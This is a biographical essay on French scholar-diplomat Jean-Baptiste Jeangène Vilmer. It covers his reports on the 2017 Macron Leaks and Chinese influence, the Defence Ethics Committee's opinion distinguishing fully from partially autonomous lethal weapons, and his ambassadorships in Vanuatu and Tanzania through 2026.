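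### How sure is the attribution?

The disinformation campaign is the easiest part to attribute, because RT, Sputnik and the American activists worked largely in the open. The hack is much harder to attribute. In April 2017 the security firm Trend Micro blamed APT28, a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Another firm, ThreatConnect, found similarities with APT28's methods but could not confirm that the group was responsible. Some leaked spreadsheets listed a Russian, Georgiy Roshka, as their last editor. The Russian news site The Insider found the same name on a conference list, next to the number of a GRU unit. But a hacker who wanted to frame Moscow could have planted the name in the spreadsheets.

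Guillaume Poupard, head of France's cybersecurity agency, told the Associated Press in June 2017 that the attack was so simple that almost anyone could have done it. The Washington Times (2017) presented this as casting doubt on Russian involvement. Poupard's own position was more neutral. Jeangène Vilmer quotes him as saying he had no evidence that the accusation against APT28 was true or false. *The Macron Leaks* (2017), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the origin might never be known.

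Jeangène Vilmer concludes that whoever did it was at least linked to Russian interests, and that the evidence as a whole suggests Moscow was involved. He cites Thomas Rid, a specialist in the subject, who soon after the leak put the likelihood of a Russian operation at about 60 per cent. He also thinks Russian intelligence and the American far right could have worked towards the same result without coordinating. He most wants investigators to find out how the files reached the Americans.

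When he wrote, the French government had not blamed anyone. The case against the GRU has since strengthened. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over operations that included the hack and leak against Macron's party. In April 2025 the French foreign ministry publicly accused the GRU of using APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 election.

### China, and the independence of a ministry's institute

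The French defence site Theatrum Belli published an early review, *Manipulations de l'information et guerres d'influence*, of the 2018 report. The reviewer complained that the report treated Russia as an enemy state but gave only four pages to China, whose methods the reviewer considered more insidious. The reviewer also suspected that the subject would have attracted less attention if Macron had not been a victim.

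In September 2021, IRSEM published *Chinese Influence Operations*, which Jeangène Vilmer wrote with Paul Charon. The second edition, published a month later, had 654 pages. The subtitle, *A Machiavellian Moment*, alludes to Machiavelli's advice that it is safer for a ruler to be feared than loved. Jeangène Vilmer and Charon argue that Beijing used to rely mainly on charm but now makes more use of infiltration and coercion, and that its methods increasingly resemble Moscow's.

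All these reports have the authority of a state institute but disclaim any official status. The 2018 report says that CAPS and IRSEM have "a degree of autonomy" and that its opinions are those of its authors alone. Yet Le Drian announced it in a speech before it was finished, and Parly attended the launch, as Jeangène Vilmer recalls in his *Préface à Les Guerres de l'information* (2021). The report ends with replies to objections it calls serious, including the suspicion that governments talk about foreign manipulation to excuse their own failures or restrict free speech.

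IRSEM's independence seems real in particular conclusions. In 2019 its director pointed towards Moscow when his government would not, and he said that parts of the French success were luck. Its independence is less clear in its choice of subjects. The section of the 2018 report on states that manipulate foreign populations covers only Russia and China, and includes little about what France or its allies do abroad. In the 2019 report, the director praised the response of a campaign whose candidate had since become president, while he himself was a senior official in that president's administration. His account may still be right, but historians with no such ties should check it.

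### The line between LAWS and PALWS

In January 2020 the ministry set up a Defence Ethics Committee and asked it for an opinion on autonomous weapons. Jeangène Vilmer was one of 18 members, alongside generals, engineers, a historian and a neurologist. The committee collectively wrote the *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), and he explained and defended it that June on War on the Rocks, in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

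The committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one whose programming lets it change its own rules of operation, particularly for attacking targets, and exceed the limits set for it. It can make decisions without human commanders assessing the situation. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) cannot change its limits. A commander assesses the situation before assigning it tasks, which may include identifying and attacking targets, within a fixed time and area. It must also have technical safeguards against misuse and failure.

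A PALWS may therefore select and attack a target without anyone approving the shot. Jeangène Vilmer cites existing weapons as examples, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The category excludes simple automated weapons such as mines.

The boundary between PALWS and LAWS is less firm than it seems from the definitions. The committee admits that in exceptional cases commanders might find it acceptable for a weapon to override its specifications. It also notes that some experts think a machine able to "modify its own programming" is a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so. A 2020 French parliamentary report had defined LAWS much more broadly, as any weapon able to choose and engage a target on its own in a changing environment. Many PALWS would be LAWS under that definition.

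The committee rejects LAWS because they would break the chain of command and take away the political authorities' constitutional freedom to direct the armed forces. It also objects that these weapons would offer no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law and would violate French soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, restraint and humanity. It says France should refuse to make or export them, but should continue research so that it can defend itself against enemy LAWS.

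The committee accepts PALWS for their speed, precision and endurance and because they keep soldiers out of danger, provided that they meet five conditions, the "5 Cs":

- **Command:** Commanders set the target, area, time and rules of engagement for each mission, and only they may change the targets or cancel the mission.
- **Risk control:** The armed forces test the weapon against ethical as well as technical standards, before it enters service and throughout its life.
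- **Compliance:** Lawyers review it at each stage, especially when it gains autonomy in identifying targets or opening fire.
- **Competence:** Everyone from operators to strategic leaders trains in its use and learns not to trust it blindly.
- **Confidence:** Engineers qualify its critical functions, and France keeps control of the hardware and software.

The committee also suggests that a weapon might destroy itself if it loses contact with its commander. This would settle the conflict in Jeangène Vilmer's 2016 code of conduct over what happens when communications fail. But an enemy could then disable the weapon by jamming its radio link.

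### A ban on what nobody wants?

Jeangène Vilmer himself raises the obvious objection that if LAWS are only the fully autonomous weapons no army wants, France gives up nothing by renouncing them and may make the weapons it does want look respectable. He had made nearly the same point in *Terminator Ethics*.

In 2021 he called the concern legitimate but said that the committee had not intended to legitimise any category of weapon. Autonomy comes in degrees, though people tend to assume that a weapon is either autonomous or not, so a separate term focuses the debate on the systems that matter. PALWS are acceptable only if they meet the conditions.

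That addresses the committee's intentions, but the objection is about the distinction's effects. A minister can still announce that France says no to killer robots while the armed forces buy weapons that choose their own targets. Whether the distinction does more than reassure the public depends on the 5 Cs, which are advice to the ministry and have no force of law. Following them would still restrict PALWS much more than merely promising to renounce LAWS.

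The change of vocabulary also makes his position seem to have changed more than it has. Under his 2015 definition, a weapon could be a LAWS without being able to change its own rules, so much of what he then wanted to regulate as LAWS is now PALWS. Several of his old safeguards return, including training, the power to cancel an attack, and limits on time and area.

Jeangène Vilmer's earlier case against a ban had depended on restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and keeping them out of towns. None of the committee's 25 guidelines sets either limit. The committee leaves the choice of targets and places to the commander, and it imagines autonomous systems helping to defend bases against people, such as snipers and commandos, as well as objects.

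The appeal to honour and dignity is also new for him. In 2016 he had dismissed the deontological case against killer robots as a belief without reason. The committee's argument differs somewhat from the one he attacked, because it concerns the dignity of the French soldiers who would use the weapon, while Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow wrote about the dignity of the people it would kill. A consequentialist could accept part of it, since the committee also fears that LAWS would cause an identity crisis in the armed forces and make them lose public support. But the opinion lists honour and dignity as reasons in their own right. Jeangène Vilmer quotes the list in his article without saying whether he has changed his mind.

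## Ambassador in the Pacific and in Tanzania, 2022–2026

Jeangène Vilmer became France's ambassador to Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands on 17 November 2022, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Liste des chefs de poste* (2026). He lived in Port Vila, Vanuatu's capital, and led a team of 25. His only earlier embassy post had been as an attaché in Turkmenistan.

In his first public statements, reported in RNZ's *France re-sets its relationship with Vanuatu* (2022), Jeangène Vilmer placed Vanuatu at the heart of French strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The country has more than 80 islands and about 320,000 people, and France and Britain ruled it jointly until 1980. It is the only Pacific state with French as an official language, and it is an hour by plane from the French territory of New Caledonia. Jeangène Vilmer saw a chance to relaunch relations because the borders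 had reopened after the pandemic and Vanuatu had just elected a new government.

In his farewell article in the Vanuatu Daily Post, *Four Years in Vanuatu* (2026), Jeangène Vilmer counts one French ministerial visit in the 29 years before 2022. In his first eight months as ambassador, two ministers, two junior ministers and President Macron visited. Macron's visit, in July 2023, was the first by a French president since Vanuatu's independence.

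### Three cyclones in a year

Cyclone Judy reached Vanuatu on 28 February 2023, and Cyclone Kevin and a magnitude 6.5 earthquake followed within days, according to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. Judy passed over the ambassador's residence. In a post that the New Caledonian newspaper LNC (2023) reproduced, Jeangène Vilmer wrote that there would be some cleaning up to do before the French interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, arrived that Saturday, and that he hoped the delegation liked grapefruit.

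Cyclone Lola hit northern Vanuatu on 25 October. The country asked for help under the FRANZ agreement, through which France, Australia and New Zealand coordinate disaster relief in the Pacific. *Vanuatu* (2023), a joint statement by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces and two other ministries, describes the French response. A surveillance aircraft from New Caledonia made two four-hour flights over the areas that Vanuatu's disaster office considered most urgent. A Puma helicopter then took a medical team to injured people in remote places, flew the most seriously injured to hospital in Port Vila, and carried technicians to repair the telephone networks. The prime minister and the ambassador used the same helicopter to visit the worst-hit islands.

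The ministries added that the operation proved France's will to be a credible and reliable actor in the region. This motive was self-interested, but it passes the non-contradiction test that Jeangène Vilmer had proposed for humanitarian wars, because the operation still provided a helicopter to people who needed one.

### The New Caledonia article

Riots broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May 2024 over French plans to change who could vote in local elections. Many Kanaks, the territory's indigenous people, feared the change would dilute their vote. By late June at least nine people had died, including two gendarmes, according to *French envoy hits back at Vanuatu's Kanak solidarity march petition* (Mwai, 2024).

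Vanuatu's leaders sided with the Kanaks. Deputy Prime Minister Matai Seremaiah did not condone the violence but called it a reminder of "the unfinished business of decolonisation", according to PINA's *Vanuatu calls on France to engage peacefully with New Caledonia independence leaders* (2024). He strongly opposed the electoral changes. Prime Minister Charlot Salwai said that the events "could have been avoided if the French government had listened", according to RNZ's *'We must not ethnicise the events'* (2024). On 7 June Vanuatu's council of chiefs, the Malvatumauri, led several hundred people to the French embassy with a petition.

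Jeangène Vilmer answered the petition on 26 June in the Vanuatu Daily Post, with *Understanding the Caledonian crisis* (2024). His main argument is that decolonisation means self-determination, which need not end in independence. Under UN resolutions, a people may also choose to join another state or to associate freely with it. He points out that New Caledonians had voted against independence three times:

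| Referendum | Against independence | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.67% | 81.01% |
| 2020 | 53.26% | 85.69% |
| 2021 | 96.50% | 43.87% |

Independence parties boycotted the third vote. Jeangène Vilmer argues that this was their choice, that it does not invalidate the result, and that the UN has not questioned the vote's legitimacy. This is a reasonable legal argument, but the 2021 result is weak evidence of what New Caledonians wanted. Almost 47 per cent had voted for independence in 2020, and most of them are much more likely to have stayed at home the next year than to have changed their minds. According to RNZ, Henry Puna, then secretary general of the Pacific Islands Forum, had accused France of disrespecting Kanak custom in the run-up to the third vote.

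He answers those who think only Kanaks should have voted by citing the Nouméa Accord of 1998, which independence parties also signed. The accord recognises the Kanaks as the first occupants but also the legitimacy of the other communities that helped to build the territory. Kanaks made up 41.2 per cent of the population in 2019 and Europeans 24 per cent. This argument could support giving more residents a vote in local elections, but the article does not mention the electoral changes that had set off the riots and that Seremaiah had objected to.

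He concedes that Kanaks are worse off in living standards, jobs and schooling. He lists the French state's responses, including land reform, management training and more than €700 million in aid to the nickel industry since 2016. He writes that the gap in GDP per head has narrowed, then quotes Macron's admission that economic and social inequalities have increased. Both may be true of different measures, but he does not reconcile them.

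The petition also called for an end to military operations. He replied that there were none, only police and gendarmes enforcing the law with proportionate force against armed rioters who had robbed gun shops and blocked the road to the international airport. PINA had reported in May that France had sent 1,000 soldiers. The disagreement may be partly about words, because French gendarmes have military status even when they do police work.

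His weakest answer is to the demand for independent international investigations, which he considers unnecessary because independent courts were already dealing with the offenders. But trying rioters does not establish whether the police used too much force, and petitioners who objected to the conduct of French forces were unlikely to be satisfied with French courts.

Near the end, he complains of "fake news" that presents the riots as a conflict between communities, although the 2018 report he co-wrote rejected the term "fake news". He gives no example, so readers cannot tell whether he means invented stories or unwelcome interpretations.

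The unrest also cut air links between New Caledonia and Vanuatu for several months. In his farewell article, he recalls that French military aircraft carried Vanuatu students, French citizens and people who needed medical care.

### The earthquake of December 2024

At 12.47 p.m. on 17 December 2024, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck about 30 kilometres west of Port Vila. It affected around 80,000 people, a quarter of Vanuatu's population, according to a report on ReliefWeb's *Vanuatu* page. The French embassy shared a building with other diplomatic missions, including the American embassy on the ground floor. The ambassador posted that day that the quake had torn his embassy in two and crushed the American one below it (Shepparton News, 2024). His staff were safe, but there were many victims elsewhere, and the city had no water or electricity.

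France, Australia and New Zealand again organised relief together. By his account, they evacuated hundreds of people and reached isolated communities under Vanuatu's leadership. The embassy moved to another site. The French foreign ministry later awarded him a medal of honour for acts of courage and dedication, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis.

### The quarrels of May 2026

In Port Vila, he worked on closer trade between Vanuatu and New Caledonia. RNZ (2025) reported that he had discussed it with Vanuatu's trade minister, Samson Samsen, and expected New Caledonian business leaders to visit. Vanuatu held a trade forum for this purpose in early May 2026, but Christian Téin, president of the pro-independence Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front (FLNKS), led the New Caledonian delegation. Téin had until recently been in custody in France awaiting trial on charges connected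 with the 2024 unrest. New Caledonia's trade minister suspended work on the planned trade agreement.

Johnny Blades reports in *French ambassador's social media diplomacy lands poorly in Vanuatu* that the ambassador protested in a series of Facebook posts that officials had welcomed the head of "an opposition political party with no jurisdiction in this matter" as the delegation's leader. Vanuatu's government answered that the delegation had New Caledonia's full approval. It called the posts "extremely unfortunate" and urged the ambassador to use diplomatic channels.

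He seems to have been right about the delegation, because New Caledonia's own government had already declared that the delegates had no official capacity. The complaint about Facebook is harder to dismiss, because he met Vanuatu's foreign minister, Marc Ati, the same week and could have made his point privately.

A second quarrel concerned Matthew and Hunter, two islets that both France and Vanuatu claim and that affect the maritime boundary with New Caledonia. In PINA's *Former Vanuatu PM Salwai, Kilman question France's commitment on Matthew and Hunter* (2026), Jeangène Vilmer blames the slow progress of the talks largely on changes of government in Vanuatu. He says Macron and Prime Minister Ishmael Kalsakau wanted to pursue the matter in 2023, but Kalsakau lost a vote of no confidence. He adds that the next prime minister, Sato Kilman, was in office for barely a month and never raised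 it with him, and that Salwai, who served for nearly 500 days, never made it a priority.

Both men rejected this account. Kilman said he had not raised the subject because Macron had indicated it would be resolved before December 2023, which did not happen. "France is not serious," he concluded. Salwai said the two sides discussed the islets at every bilateral meeting, and that Macron told him there was no issue when he raised them in 2024. Salwai could have mentioned the islets at every meeting without pressing for formal negotiations, so his account does not entirely contradict the one he rejected. But if Macron did say that, France was also responsible for the delay.

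The talks resumed after Prime Minister Jotham Napat met Macron in Paris in July 2025. Negotiators held their first meeting in Port Vila on 20 and 21 November 2025 and expected to meet again in Paris in 2026. If they fail to agree, the dispute could move to the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The ambassador also accused the Daily Post of quoting him out of context and attributing to him a press statement he had never made. He had some reason to be wary of the paper, because in 2024 its reporter Mwai had summarised his New Caledonia article using several sentences in quotation marks that do not appear in the text on his website.

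Other business continued during these quarrels. That same week, he and Deputy Prime Minister Johnny Koanapo opened a freight service between Nouméa, Port Vila and Luganville, the first such link in about 15 years. In his farewell article of 25 July, he wrote that "no single unresolved issue should obscure" the wider relationship. He cited nearly €2 million a year in scholarships, about €6 million for the National University and €18 million for submarine cable sensors that will help detect earthquakes and tsunamis. These are mostly sums spent or promised, and he acknowledged that many of the projects had only begun to produce results.

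### Books published from Port Vila

Jeangène Vilmer continued to publish during the posting. Most of the details that follow come from his CV, which he updated in November 2024. PUF published his 170-page book *Pour une éthique du renseignement* ("For an ethics of intelligence") in 2023. He then edited *Les Mondes du renseignement* (PUF, 2024) with Paul Charon, with whom he had written IRSEM's study of Chinese influence. The 584-page collection covers approaches to intelligence, the people and organisations involved and what is at stake. A commercial publisher, Éditions des Équateurs, also published the third edition of the Chinese influence study in 2024, in French and at 727 pages.

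*Le Réveil stratégique* ("The strategic awakening", Seuil, 2024) is a 240-page essay on what its subtitle calls "permanent war". General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of staff of the French armed forces, contributed to it, as did the historian Beatrice Heuser, Michel Goya, Olivier Schmitt and Alexandre Jubelin, with whom Jeangène Vilmer had founded Le Rubicon. He still co-directs the website and, from 2022 to 2024, co-directed a series of eight books drawn from its articles.

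He left the Defence Ethics Committee in 2023. A search found no publications by him on military AI from 2025 or 2026. The Network for Strategic Analysis updated his profile after his next appointment, but its selection of his works includes no book published after 2024.

### Tanzania

Jeangène Vilmer became ambassador-designate to Tanzania on 10 August 2026. Anne-Sophie Avé had still held the post in May. An ambassador formally takes up the role by presenting credentials to the head of state. Jeangène Vilmer presented his to President Samia Suluhu Hassan at State House in Dar es Salaam on 15 October, the same day as the envoys of the United States, Egypt, the European Union and Finland, as Takwa (2026) reports in *Dr Samia welcomes to Tanzania envoys from US, France, EU*.

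His early public remarks were about tourism. In *France pledges to bolster ties with Tanzania in promoting tourism* (2026), Said describes the ambassador's visit to the Arusha police station that serves tourists and diplomats. He praised the police for protecting foreign visitors and encouraged the French to keep holidaying in Tanzania. Because many French citizens travel there, he wanted the embassy and the police to work closely together. He also stressed security during the Africa Cup of Nations, the football tournament that Tanzania is due to co-host. The report appeared on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after he presented his credentials.
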